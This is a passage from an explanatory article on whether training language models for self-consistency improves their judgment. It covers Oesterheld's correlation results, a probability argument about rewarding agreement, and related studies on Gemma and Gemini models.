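where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the observed averages, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the ratings, and $n$ is the number of ratings of each version. The subtraction removes the noise floor. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2 and there are 20 of each, chance alone produces an average squared difference of 0.004. Oesterheld also divided the result by how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't score well by giving everything the same rating.

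| Comparison | Correlation between inconsistency and judging error |
|---|---|
| 32 models with the same prompt | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature | 0.24 |
| Claude 3 Haiku with 105 combinations | 0.03 |

Better judges tended to be more consistent across the 32 models, but the correlation fell to 0.19 when Oesterheld included an outlier he had left out. A reader commented on the post that consistency under rewording rises with general capability, which could explain much of the relationship.

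The comparison within GPT-5 Nano is more useful because the weights stay the same. It suggests that a developer who picked a prompt for its consistency would tend to get slightly better judgment from the model. With a correlation of 0.24, a prompt two standard deviations more consistent than average should have a judging error about half a standard deviation below average. Noise in both measurements tends to weaken the observed correlation, so the true one may be higher. The result for Claude 3 Haiku doesn't clearly support the same conclusion, and Oesterheld couldn't collect more data because Anthropic had retired the model.

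Choosing among random prompts is also a much weaker form of pressure than training. Training could make a model consistent without careful thought, for example by teaching it a stock position on every topic.

Some arithmetic shows when rewarding agreement should help. Suppose a model answers two wordings of a yes-or-no question, and each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the other. The chance that the two answers agree is

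$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, independently, and each answer has probability $p$ of being right. At $p = 0.7$, both answers are right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 84% of cases. At $p = 0.4$, agreeing answers are right in only 31% of cases. The chance of agreement rises as $p$ moves away from one half in either direction. A reward for agreement therefore pushes the model toward whichever answer it already gives more often, which raises its accuracy on questions it usually gets right and lowers it on the others.

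A model's mistakes are rarely independent in practice, because it can repeat the same one in every wording of a question. This weakens the case for rewarding agreement. In tests by Mancoridis and Hitzig, the most self-consistent models also repeated more clinical mistakes. Consistency checks across different questions are harder to pass by accident than checks across paraphrases, because a false belief has to fit with many others. But a set of beliefs worked out carefully from a false premise could still pass every check. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating consistency and validity separately.

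The best evidence from actual training that consistency improves judgment is modest. Irpan and colleagues trained two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models for consistency without giving them the right answers, and their MMLU scores rose by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Practice with multiple-choice questions could explain these gains, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost accuracy in the same study.

A more decisive experiment would use hard questions whose answers the researchers know but keep out of the training. They could reward one copy of a model for agreeing with itself across rewordings and related questions, and train another copy equally on the same questions without that reward. If the first copy then judged new questions better than the second, including on subjects the original model usually got wrong, Oesterheld's hope would have much stronger support. If it did better only on subjects the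 original model usually got right, the training would have reinforced the model's existing opinions without improving its judgment.
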